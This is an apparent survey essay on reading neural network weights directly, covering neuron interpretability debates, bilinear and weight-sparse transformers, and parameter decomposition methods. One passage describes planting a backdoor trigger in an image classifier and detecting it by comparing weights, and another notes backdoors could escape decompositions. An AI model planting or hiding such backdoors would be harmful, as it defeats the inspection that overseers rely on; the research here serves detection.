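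In a stream with thousands of entries, one feature usually has a much smaller effect on the total. The tiny transformer with "utions" did not have this problem because it had no normalisation, but most language models have it.

### Too many weights, each with too little to do

At one weight per second, reading the smallest Llama 3 model would take about 250 years. Automation would help if individual weights had describable functions, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026). They set one MLP weight at a time to zero, ran the model and recorded where its predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". They counted a rule as good if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance,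 and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

Rules that were reliable on new text existed for 1.5% of the sampled weights in one ordinary small transformer and 0.4% in another, Pythia-70m. In two models whose training had forced most weights to zero, the figures were 15% and 9.6% of the remaining weights. The figures for the ordinary models may be low partly because hardly any single weight in them had much effect. There is little to describe about a weight that has almost no effect of its own, even if the group it belongs to does something simple.

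### The 2026 dispute over neurons

Neurons are the obvious larger unit, but most researchers gave up on them because they seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The most famous example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small language model on a 14-point scale of interpretability, and the median neuron got 0. The same year, an OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

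Nick Cammarata, who started that OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, reversed his position in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence. The car-and-cat neuron detects a V shape that cars and cats share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. InceptionV1's last layer was indeed hard to interpret, but Cammarata blames its architecture. In that layer, 99–100% of the neurons became easy to interpret with improvements that engineers had since made for other reasons, even though the training data and model size stayed the same.

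Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion weights. Neurons in many current models can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures seem to have grown from a single idea. One neuron that began by detecting "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

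Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one topic and on how many weak activations to include. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines and to voyages in general, which could be counted as one topic or, more strictly, as three.

*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's, since someone could know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together.

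A month later, Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which splits its MLPs into many "experts" and sends each token to a few of them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts on each forward pass, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. This test was fairly easy, though, because the comparison was with random text. A description that was too broad, such as "American place names" for a neuron that detects Colorado, would probably do well too.

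The first result may look different in other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For Goodfire's model, the share rises from 7.8% to about 18% when the count includes an always-on expert that Tigges and colleagues had left alone. These results suggest that a complete explanation of one predicted word gets longer as models grow, but they don't show that neurons have muddled meanings.

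Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons write rather than what activates them. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1, for example, adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This seems to conflict with Manvi and Tajreen's finding that word lists from early MLPs reveal almost nothing about the output. Both could be right if the meaning stays fixed but the output vocabulary is a poor way to read it.

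### What clean neurons would mean for static inspection

All of these researchers ran their models. Cammarata looked at the text that activates each neuron, Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off to see what changed, and Tigges and colleagues did both. So even if they are right, nobody has shown that an inspector could work out what a neuron does from the weights alone.

Static inspection would still benefit a lot. A neuron's input and output weights are in the file, so inspectors wouldn't need to train a second network on recorded activations to find the right units. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) points out that a neuron always adds the same vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. That vector is one column of a weight matrix. Once someone had run the model to label its neurons, others could read the connections between them,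 as Voss and colleagues did for the car detector in InceptionV1.

But clean neurons wouldn't remove the interference between them. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the stream has much more need for compression. The "utions" example fits this view, since the path from "IN" to "utions" doesn't pass through any neurons.

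The smallest Llama 3 model has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total. That makes roughly 100 billion pairs in which one neuron is in an earlier layer than the other, and all of them connect through the same stream of 4,096 dimensions. Nearly all of those pairs have a nonzero virtual weight, whether or not the model uses the connection.

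## Can a network be designed so that its weights are readable?

Some researchers change a network's design so that training produces weights that are easier to read. One design replaces the nonlinear function in each MLP with multiplication, so ordinary algebra can describe everything the layer does. Another forces nearly all the weights to be zero, which leaves far fewer connections to explain.

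### Multiplying two sums

Each unit in a bilinear layer calculates two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them together, with no ReLU to switch the unit on and off. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) shows how to read such a layer's weights.

Take a unit with two inputs and the weights w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1):

(w·x)(v·x) = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂²

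For any number of inputs, the product expands into a sum of products of input pairs, each with a fixed weight. A square table called the interaction matrix holds these weights, with the weight for xᵢ·xⱼ in row i and column j. Multiplying out w and v gives the rows (1, −1) and (1, −1). But x₁·x₂ and x₂·x₁ are the same number, so only the total of their weights matters. Averaging each entry with its mirror image across the diagonal gives a symmetric matrix with the rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), written diag(1, −1).

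A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ and perpendicular eigenvectors e, and these describe the output exactly:

output = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Here the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, with eigenvectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first input raises the output, the second lowers it, and they don't interact. This holds for all input values, and we found it without running the network.

Exclusive-or is even simpler. If both sets of weights are (1, −1), the output is (x₁ − x₂)², which is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match. The matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, 2, whose eigenvector points along (1, −1), so the output depends only on the difference between the inputs.

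The symmetric matrix is also the same for different weights that compute the same function. Swapping w and v, or doubling one and halving the other, changes the stored weights but not the matrix. When several units feed one output, the sum of their matrices describes that output.

### Pictures from the weights

Pearce and colleagues trained image classifiers with one bilinear layer to recognise handwritten digits. For each digit, they calculated the interaction matrix behind its score and used the embedding weights to turn the matrix's eigenvectors into pictures. Only a small fraction of each digit's 512 eigenvalues were far from zero. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top in different positions, and the next two detect the bottom curve. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%.

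The pictures also revealed a flaw in models trained without added noise. Some of their eigenvectors focused on stray pixels that are rarely active in real images. Pearce and colleagues used this to build patterns by hand that, when added to the outer edge of an image, make the model mistake it for a chosen digit. They needed forward passes only to confirm that the patterns worked.

Another test used a 2023 puzzle in which a network labels images by their similarity to a secret picture. Other researchers had solved it using several methods, knowledge of the dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues couldn't read the original network, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task. It had one large eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector showed the secret picture, a handwritten 1.

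Image classifiers are easier to read because pixels and digit labels have known meanings. Pearce and colleagues also studied a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. To get features for its middle layers, they had to run the model and train sparse autoencoders on its activations. They could then read from the weights how a layer combines those features.

Their main example is a circuit that flips the expected sentiment of the next word after a negation such as "not". It works like an AND gate, because it needs both a sentiment feature and a negation feature. The simplest such gate is the product of two inputs:

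x₁·x₂ = ½·((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½·((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½. When only one input is present, the two squares are equal and cancel. The real circuit also has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Pearce and colleagues used only those two to predict the output feature's activation, with a correlation of 0.66. They say they cherry-picked this circuit, but across three language models, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 for most output features. They counted only inputs on which the feature was active, which leaves out false alarms.

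### What bilinear layers cost

Language models with bilinear layers perform almost as well as ordinary ones. Pearce and colleagues found that they reached the same loss in the same training time, and a slightly worse loss on the same amount of data. Applying this kind of algebra to a whole transformer also requires replacing the softmax in attention. Logan Riggs did this in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (2026) by multiplying two attention patterns together. The resulting model, with about 500 million weights, needed roughly 4% more data than an ordinary one to reach the same loss.

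Riggs's own estimate, allowing for caveats, ranges from 15% worse to 10% better. Smaller versions did much worse than ordinary models, perhaps because Riggs used settings that others had tuned for softmax attention at that size. As far as these papers show, nobody has published a comparison at the scale of current commercial models.

### Several layers at once

Stacking bilinear layers brings back some of the complexity. One layer multiplies inputs in pairs, two layers multiply them in groups of up to four, and three layers in groups of up to eight. With 256 inputs, the formula for three layers has about 500 trillion possible terms.

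Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, avoid writing out the formula. Their algorithm goes through the network layer by layer and finds the directions that matter most to the whole network's output. In a three-layer classifier for photographs of house numbers, which is about 85% accurate, they could remove about 70% of the model's dimensions without losing accuracy. Ordinary SVD, applied to each layer separately, missed most of this structure.

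The remaining weights form a tree that is fairly easy to follow. The bottom layer contains edge detectors and rough digit shapes, the next two mostly add a few of these together, and the last one does most of the multiplying. Adding shapes is linear, so this network makes little use of its depth. A one-layer version was already 83.8% accurate. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models with more complicated interactions to be harder to read.

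The paper's abstract says that bilinear networks match the accuracy of ordinary ones, but in the paper's comparison, ReLU networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate at every depth from one to four layers.

The same algebra can measure how far two networks compute the same function. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, tested this by planting a backdoor in a house-number classifier, so that a small black diamond made it answer "9". They compared versions of the model saved before and after the change, and measured how sharply each method separated the two groups:

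| What they compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Answers on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| The functions, calculated from the weights | 0.24 |
| The same, for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Answers on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The weights therefore showed that something about the digit 9 had changed, even to someone who didn't know the trigger. But the method needs a version of the network from before the tampering for comparison, and these scores don't show what the trigger looks like.

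### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights available and gradually lowered the number they kept. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

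A neuron in a weight-sparse model can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many entries. Sparsity also gives the stream's coordinates a meaning they lack in ordinary models, because rotating the stream would make many of the zero weights nonzero. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes weight sparsity as a straightforward way to ensure there are no interference weights.

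To measure how readable the models were, the team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm pruned the model to the smallest circuit that still performed well, fixing every other part at its average activation. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

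The circuit for closing a string has only nine connections:

1. In the first layer, one MLP neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector as its key. The query at the final position is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the positive or negative value to the final position, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

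Gao and colleagues also traced how a model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The average falls as the text gets longer, so a long nested list can look like a simple one. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. As this mechanism would predict, the full model often fails to close long nested lists correctly. Ordinary models of similar ability make the same mistake, so studying the sparse model revealed a flaw in models the team hadn't analyzed.

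Finding these circuits required running the models. Gao and colleagues hope that, once someone has labelled the neurons, researchers will be able to find circuits just by following the connections. The quotation-mark circuit is promising because its main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine it uses. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and the team thinks that circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

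Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it less capable. Making a model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes it more capable and easier to interpret, but keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights has proved difficult.

### Circuits the model may not use

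A small circuit is a good explanation only if the full model works the same way. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks and a weaker advantage on the third. Drori also found several signs that pruning can produce circuits the full model doesn't use.

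For one test, Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model had to put "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 parts that was more than 95% accurate. The real version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 parts. The nonsense task took more, which is somewhat reassuring, but pruning still found a circuit for something the model had no reason to learn.

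The most worrying test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be the pronoun for the first person, "him". Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. These rules give different answers when the sentence has two men or two women. On those sentences, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it almost none because they used the second rule.

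Drori's pruning set the removed parts to zero instead of to their average values. That gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects it also made them less faithful. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. The results therefore don't show that OpenAI's circuits are wrong. Gao and colleagues also found that removing only the circuit's parts from the full model badly hurt performance, and their prediction about long lists held in the unpruned model. That prediction gives me more reason to trust the bracket explanation than the circuit's small size does.

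### One weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's rules for when a single weight matters, introduced in the previous section, have to hold across all the text a model normally handles, because the researchers did not prune for a particular task. For each weight, a language model wrote 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, which could look up to eight tokens in either direction. The researchers discarded any rule that applied to more than half the text.

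Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the rule applies cuts the increase to 0.0002, which undoes 80% of the damage. Restoring it only everywhere else cuts the increase to 0.0009, which undoes 10%. The score is the smaller of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), so the rule scores 80% and passes the 75% threshold. A rule that picked half the text at random would score about 50%.

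One weight in OpenAI's sparse model scored perfectly with the rule that the current token is "import" or "from". Another weight, from the quotation-mark circuit, scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, but 0.83 when they could also use tokens up to eight positions back. A low score may therefore mean only that the rules are too simple.

The researchers then scored each weight on ten separate batches of new text. They counted a weight as robustly interpretable only if its rule passed and its score was reliably better than an uninterpretable weight's. In OpenAI's sparse model, 15.0% of the nonzero weights met this standard, as did 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5% in Drori's ordinary model and 0.4% in Pythia-70m.

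In the sparse models, 85–90% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between weights. In Pythia, only 47% did, and the rest depended on which text the researchers used.

The study's abstracts give higher figures. The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for ordinary ones, which are the rates for passing a single check on new text. The fuller paper's abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models without defining the count. Both ends of that range are above the robust rates, so the abstract evidently uses a looser standard. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but sparse models always had higher rates than ordinary ones.

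Looking at weights separately can reveal details that activations don't show. A neuron in Drori's sparse model looks like a detector for verbs of speech, such as "said" and "whispered". Among its 20 most influential input weights, six respond to such verbs, but three others reduce its activation on words such as "thought" and "believed".

This is still dynamic inspection, because writing and testing the rules both required running the model. The rules describe when a weight matters, but not what it computes. Someone given only the sparse weight file would have fewer connections to examine, but no labels for most of them.

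### Does this help with the models people use?

One objection is that leading AI companies don't build their models this way. Gao and colleagues largely agree in the case of weight-sparse transformers, saying it will be infeasible to train the most advanced models like this or to fully explain one with their method.

Gao and colleagues suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones. In a post introducing the paper, Gao aims to fully understand a model about as capable as GPT-3. If large and small models use similar circuits, researchers would then know what to look for in larger ones. The shared failure on long lists is some evidence for this idea, but it is only one simple behaviour.

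The team has also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate one model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to produce the other type of mark. A second test, on colons in code, had a weaker effect. The team proposes building such a sparse model for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception. This would take less computation than explaining everything the ordinary model does.

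The objection is weaker for bilinear layers because many leading models already use similar layers. In *If you're interpreting less than 1B parameter models* (2026), Riggs points out that DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 use SwiGLU layers, which also multiply two weighted sums but first pass one of them through a nonlinear function. Removing that function makes the layer bilinear. But the algebra doesn't work with the function in place, so a method for bilinear layers doesn't automatically apply to SwiGLU.

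Riggs also argues that readable models needn't compete with the most advanced ones. A company might accept a less capable model for a specialised job, such as running an electric grid, if engineers could verify how it worked. But Riggs can't yet interpret a bilinear transformer even the size of the smallest GPT-2, and describes reverse engineering such models as "STILL REALLY HARD". The bilinear design is cheaper, but it has not yet produced a language model that anyone can read in full. The design with the clearest language circuits is too expensive to use widely.

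Other researchers try to make existing weights readable instead of training a new model. For example, *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites a trained model's weight matrices as products of matrices that are mostly zeros.

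## Can an ordinary network's weights be split into readable parts?

Parameter decomposition splits a trained model's weights into a sum of simpler parts, only a few of which the model needs for any one input. Researchers hope that each part does one job that a person can describe.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guesses. They argue that neurons, attention heads and layers are all poor choices of part. Cammarata disputes this for neurons in an October 2026 essay, but even if neurons are a good choice, attention layers have none and would still need to be divided some other way.

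### Many ways to split a matrix

The basic part is a rank-one matrix u·vᵀ, built from two vectors. It takes the dot product of the input with the "read" vector v and outputs the "write" vector u scaled by the result. SVD also produces rank-one matrices, but it requires their directions to be perpendicular. Parameter decomposition drops this requirement, so it can find more parts than the weight matrix has dimensions.

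Without the rule, there are infinitely many ways to split a matrix. Here are two for the 2 × 2 identity matrix:

identity = (1, 0)·(1, 0)ᵀ + (0, 1)·(0, 1)ᵀ

identity = ½·(1, 1)·(1, 1)ᵀ + ½·(1, −1)·(1, −1)ᵀ

Both sums are exact. If the network's inputs always lie along (1, 0) or (0, 1), the upper split is better, because each input involves only one of its pieces but both pieces of the lower split. If the inputs lie along (1, 1) or (1, −1), the lower split is better. The matrix doesn't show which inputs the network receives. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) points out that the weights alone don't specify which parts correspond to mechanisms the model uses.

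### Four demands

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed that the parts should add up to the original weights, that the network should need as few of them as possible on any input, and that each should be as simple as possible. For example, if a model has stored the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers, those weights should form one part, and removing that part should leave the model's answers about other things unchanged.

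A useless decomposition can still meet these requirements. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes one with a separate part for each training text, built only to produce the right output on that text. One more part makes up the difference, so that the total equals the original weights. Each text then needs only one part, but the result is a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the network works.

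Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a fourth requirement, that removing the unneeded parts in any combination, wholly or partly, must not change the output. The lookup table fails because leaving in some of the parts invented for other texts would change the output. Parts that cancel each other out also count as needed under this requirement. If one part raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the logit.

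### From gradients to an adversary

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, gave every part as many weights as the whole network. For each input, it used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered, kept the top few, and trained those to reproduce the network's output. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks.

A few months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey listed the method's faults in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). Splitting a network into a thousand parts took a thousand times the network's memory. The method worked only if researchers guessed fairly accurately how many parts an input needs, and the gradient estimates were often poor.

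Their replacement saves memory by using rank-one pieces that each belong to a single matrix. It trains small networks, rather than using gradients, to predict each piece's causal importance on each input, a number g between 0 and 1. It multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and checks how much the output changes. A piece with g = 1 stays at full strength, one with g = 0.4 keeps at least 40% of its strength, and one with g = 0 may be removed entirely. Training penalises both changes to the output and high values of g, so g should stay high only where the output depends on the piece. This method worked on the earlier toy networks and on two harder ones where its predecessor had failed.

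But random removals rarely include the most damaging combinations. On language models, Bushnaq and colleagues found that an optimiser could pick combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal made the output worse than random. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), runs such an optimiser throughout training, so the pieces have to withstand the removals it picks.

VPD also corrects a flaw in the measure of simplicity. A single rank-one piece can serve two unrelated purposes, for instance one when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. VPD adds a term that penalizes one piece needed on half of all tokens slightly more than two pieces combined that are each needed on a quarter, which encourages splitting such a piece.

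### Ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights that they had trained on a large collection of text. They left out the embedding and unembedding matrices and split the other 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces. Only 9,972 of these pieces ended up in use, and the model needs an average of 205 of them for each token.

With all the pieces, the model's loss is 2.72, almost the same as the original's 2.71. With only the pieces that VPD marks as needed, the loss rises to 2.94. The original model reached that loss about 12% of the way through training, so the pieces VPD marks as unneeded still contribute something.

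Many pieces have clear roles. In the second layer's attention, one responds to the word "it", another to "and", "or" and "but", and another to words about time. A language model labeled the 10,000 most active pieces using examples of text that each responds to. Its labels missed some patterns, such as responses to a token's position near the start of a text.

### Fixed and data-dependent links

In an attention layer, a query piece and a key piece together add an amount to the score between two tokens. For a given head, it is

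contribution = (x·v_Q) × (u_Qᵀ·R·u_K) × (v_K·x′)

Here x is the stream vector of the current token and x′ that of an earlier one, both after normalisation. R is a rotation that depends on the distance between them, which is how this model encodes word order. Bushnaq and colleagues call this product the data-dependent interaction strength. Their static interaction strength keeps the middle factor but replaces the outer ones with the lengths of the two read vectors:

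static strength = ± |v_Q| × (u_Qᵀ·R·u_K) × |v_K|

Suppose both read vectors have length 1 and the middle factor is 6. The static strength, which shows what the two pieces would do if both were active, is then 6 (or −6) for every text. The data-dependent strength shows what they do on a particular text. If the current token has a dot product of 2 with the query's read vector and the earlier token has a dot product of 1.5 with the key's, the pair adds 18 to the score. If the earlier token's dot product is 0, the pair adds nothing.

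Even the static measure requires one fact from running the model. Reversing both u and v in one piece leaves the piece unchanged, because the minus signs cancel, but flips the sign of its static strength. To choose the sign, the researchers check whether each piece's activation is usually positive or negative when the piece matters.

They used both measures to study how the model attends to the previous token. One head in the second layer gives about 60% of its attention to that token, so most researchers would call it a "previous-token head", but other heads in the layer also contribute to this behaviour. One query piece and one key piece, each needed on more than 96% of tokens, have a high static strength at short distances in several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all of those heads, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference.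 Analysing one head's QK matrix at a time would have split this behaviour into several parts.

The measures differ for a query piece that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It is active on most of these verbs, but it usually matters only when they follow words like "it" or "there". The static strengths explain why, since the piece has strong links to two key pieces, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". Running the model also showed that a verb sometimes wrongly attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

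### The princess and her crown

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her", to which it gives a probability of 59%. They searched for the smallest set of pieces that preserves this prediction. Without an adversary, the search kept just six, which form two paths:

- Two MLP pieces in the first layer respond to "princess", and two attention pieces in the last layer carry information about femaleness to the next position.
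- Two MLP pieces in the third layer respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun such as "her" more likely.

The six pieces can produce the answer, but they aren't a complete explanation, because they can't counteract other parts of the model that make different words more likely. Alone, they give "her" a probability of 90%, higher than the full model does, and they also work for "The lady lost". But when an adversary chose which of the other pieces to restore, and how strongly, the probability fell below 0.05%.

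When the search included an adversary, the set grew to 150 pieces, and the probability under attack was 44%. The researchers don't try to explain all 150. Their result supports Drori's warning about unfaithful pruned circuits, and they suspect much published work on circuits has this problem.

The same search on "The prince lost" found six pieces that predict "his". Those six still predicted "his" when the researchers ran them on the princess sentence, which suggests that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something signals otherwise.

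### Editing one piece by hand

If a piece does one job, changing it should change only that job. The researchers picked a piece in the third layer that matters on the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write vector with the direction that raises the logit of "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They also knew from running the model that this piece's activation is negative on emoticons, so they had to reverse the new vector.

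Goodfire's *Paper Summary* says the edit's side effects are about as low as those of fine-tuning, though a performance gap remains. The paper compares the edit with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With 10 examples, LoRA disturbed the text near emoticons less than the hand edit did but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers say they cherry-picked the task because the model has pieces devoted almost entirely to emoticons. The edit is therefore good evidence that they understood this piece, but weak evidence that editing by hand is a practical alternative to training.

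### Learning the features first

A rival route begins with activations. A transcoder is a second network that learns to imitate an MLP using many more units, only a few of which are active at once. Each unit is a feature with a read vector and a write vector. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda showed in 2024 how to trace circuits through transcoders. Normalisation aside, an earlier feature's direct effect on a later one is

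effect = (activation of the earlier feature) × (its write vector · the later feature's read vector)

The activation depends on the text, but the dot product is a fixed virtual weight that researchers can calculate once they know the features. WeightLens, a method from *Circuit Insights* (2025), uses such weights to describe the features without collecting example texts. It suits features that depend more on the current token than on context.

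These fixed weights still include interference, so Cao and colleagues multiply the dot product by a measure of how strongly the two parts are active together on real text.

Bushnaq and colleagues object that a transcoder is a different kind of network from the MLP it imitates and can learn computations the original doesn't perform. They tested this by replacing all four of their model's MLPs at once. With each method's usual training, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. They admit the comparison was arguably unfair, because VPD trains on the model's final output while transcoders usually copy one layer at a time.

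When transcoders also trained on the final output and each received the original model's activations, the best raised the loss by only 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. When they received each other's slightly wrong outputs instead, the loss rose by about 3. Transcoders trained on those wrong outputs did badly on the original activations, which suggests that they had learned to compensate for each other's errors. VPD gave similar results in every condition.

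Transcoders also tend to split a broad feature into narrower ones when given more units. VPD, by contrast, used 6,500 to 7,000 pieces even when the number available varied eightfold.

### A rival team's test

Cao and colleagues tested VPD on larger models and got much worse results. They used it to split one weight matrix from each of three models into parts. For a given part, they showed a language model five texts, four of which activated that part, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would give a score of 0.20.

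| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

In their own version of this test, Bushnaq and colleagues had found that VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders once they ignored pieces with an importance below 0.1. Cao and colleagues tried the same cut-off, but VPD stayed near chance on the two larger models. Poor settings may explain part of this result, because Cao and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and Bushnaq and colleagues say VPD usually needs extensive tuning for each new model. Even so, none of these papers shows that VPD works on a model with billions of weights.

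Cao and colleagues combine the two routes. Each rank-one piece shares an on/off switch with a feature learned from activations, and they train the pieces to reproduce one matrix's output instead of the whole model's. They split all 72 matrices in GPT-2 small's layers and found pieces that match a circuit known from earlier work, which completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a ring to". One piece was less precise than they had hoped because it represents "the token after a name" instead of "the token after Tom".

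The training objective requires the pieces to give the right outputs on ordinary text. It doesn't require them to add up to the original matrix. That may be why the method is easier to scale, but it also means the pieces aren't guaranteed to account for everything in the file. A backdoor that never activates on the training text could be missing from them.

### How stable are the pieces?

VPD's pieces add up to the original weights, but the labels "needed" and "unneeded" are less reliable. The researchers measured how far an adversary could change the model's predictions by removing only pieces labeled unneeded, on a scale where 0 means no change. The change was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination and 25 after 160 steps, by which point the output bore little relation to the original.

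Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this but not complete robustness, and nobody knows how much is enough. Thousands of unused pieces each add a little interference, and their positive and negative effects mostly cancel. An adversary can remove all the pieces with negative effects so that the positive effects add up. Gross and colleagues had the same problem with their compact proofs.

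Different training runs also produce different pieces. The researchers repeated VPD from five random starts and matched each vector to its closest counterpart in another run. The average similarity was about 0.5, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for transcoders trained in the usual way. The researchers suspect that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, the pieces from any one run are only one of several useful descriptions of the weights.

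### Reading the weights once the parts are known

Both routes explain weights, but both find their parts by running the model. VPD's training used about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter of what the model had trained on, with several forward passes at each step. Judging by its dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model. Cao and colleagues used 2 billion tokens for each of the matrices in their comparison.

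Once someone has split the weights and labelled the pieces, a reader with only the files could calculate which query pieces link strongly to which key pieces, and at what distances. The researchers found the partners of the piece for "is" this way. The reader could also follow a piece's write vector to the pieces in later layers that read it. They could delete a piece or change what it writes, but they would have to run the model to check the result.

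They could not tell which links matter on a given text, or rule out that a strong link is interference. MLPs are even harder, because several pieces feed the same neurons and the nonlinear function combines their effects. Bushnaq and colleagues measure this combined effect only roughly, by multiplying how much two pieces' weights overlap by how often both are strongly active on real text. Their diagrams of the princess circuit also show only how strongly one piece influences another on that sentence, and nobody could calculate the model's answer from them.

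The labels might be most useful for reading a second weights file, such as a fine-tuned version of the same model. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest describing each training update as strengthening, weakening or altering known pieces, or applying VPD to the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Expressing that difference in terms of existing pieces would take only arithmetic on the two files, and any part those pieces didn't account for would be new. Neither team has tried this yet.

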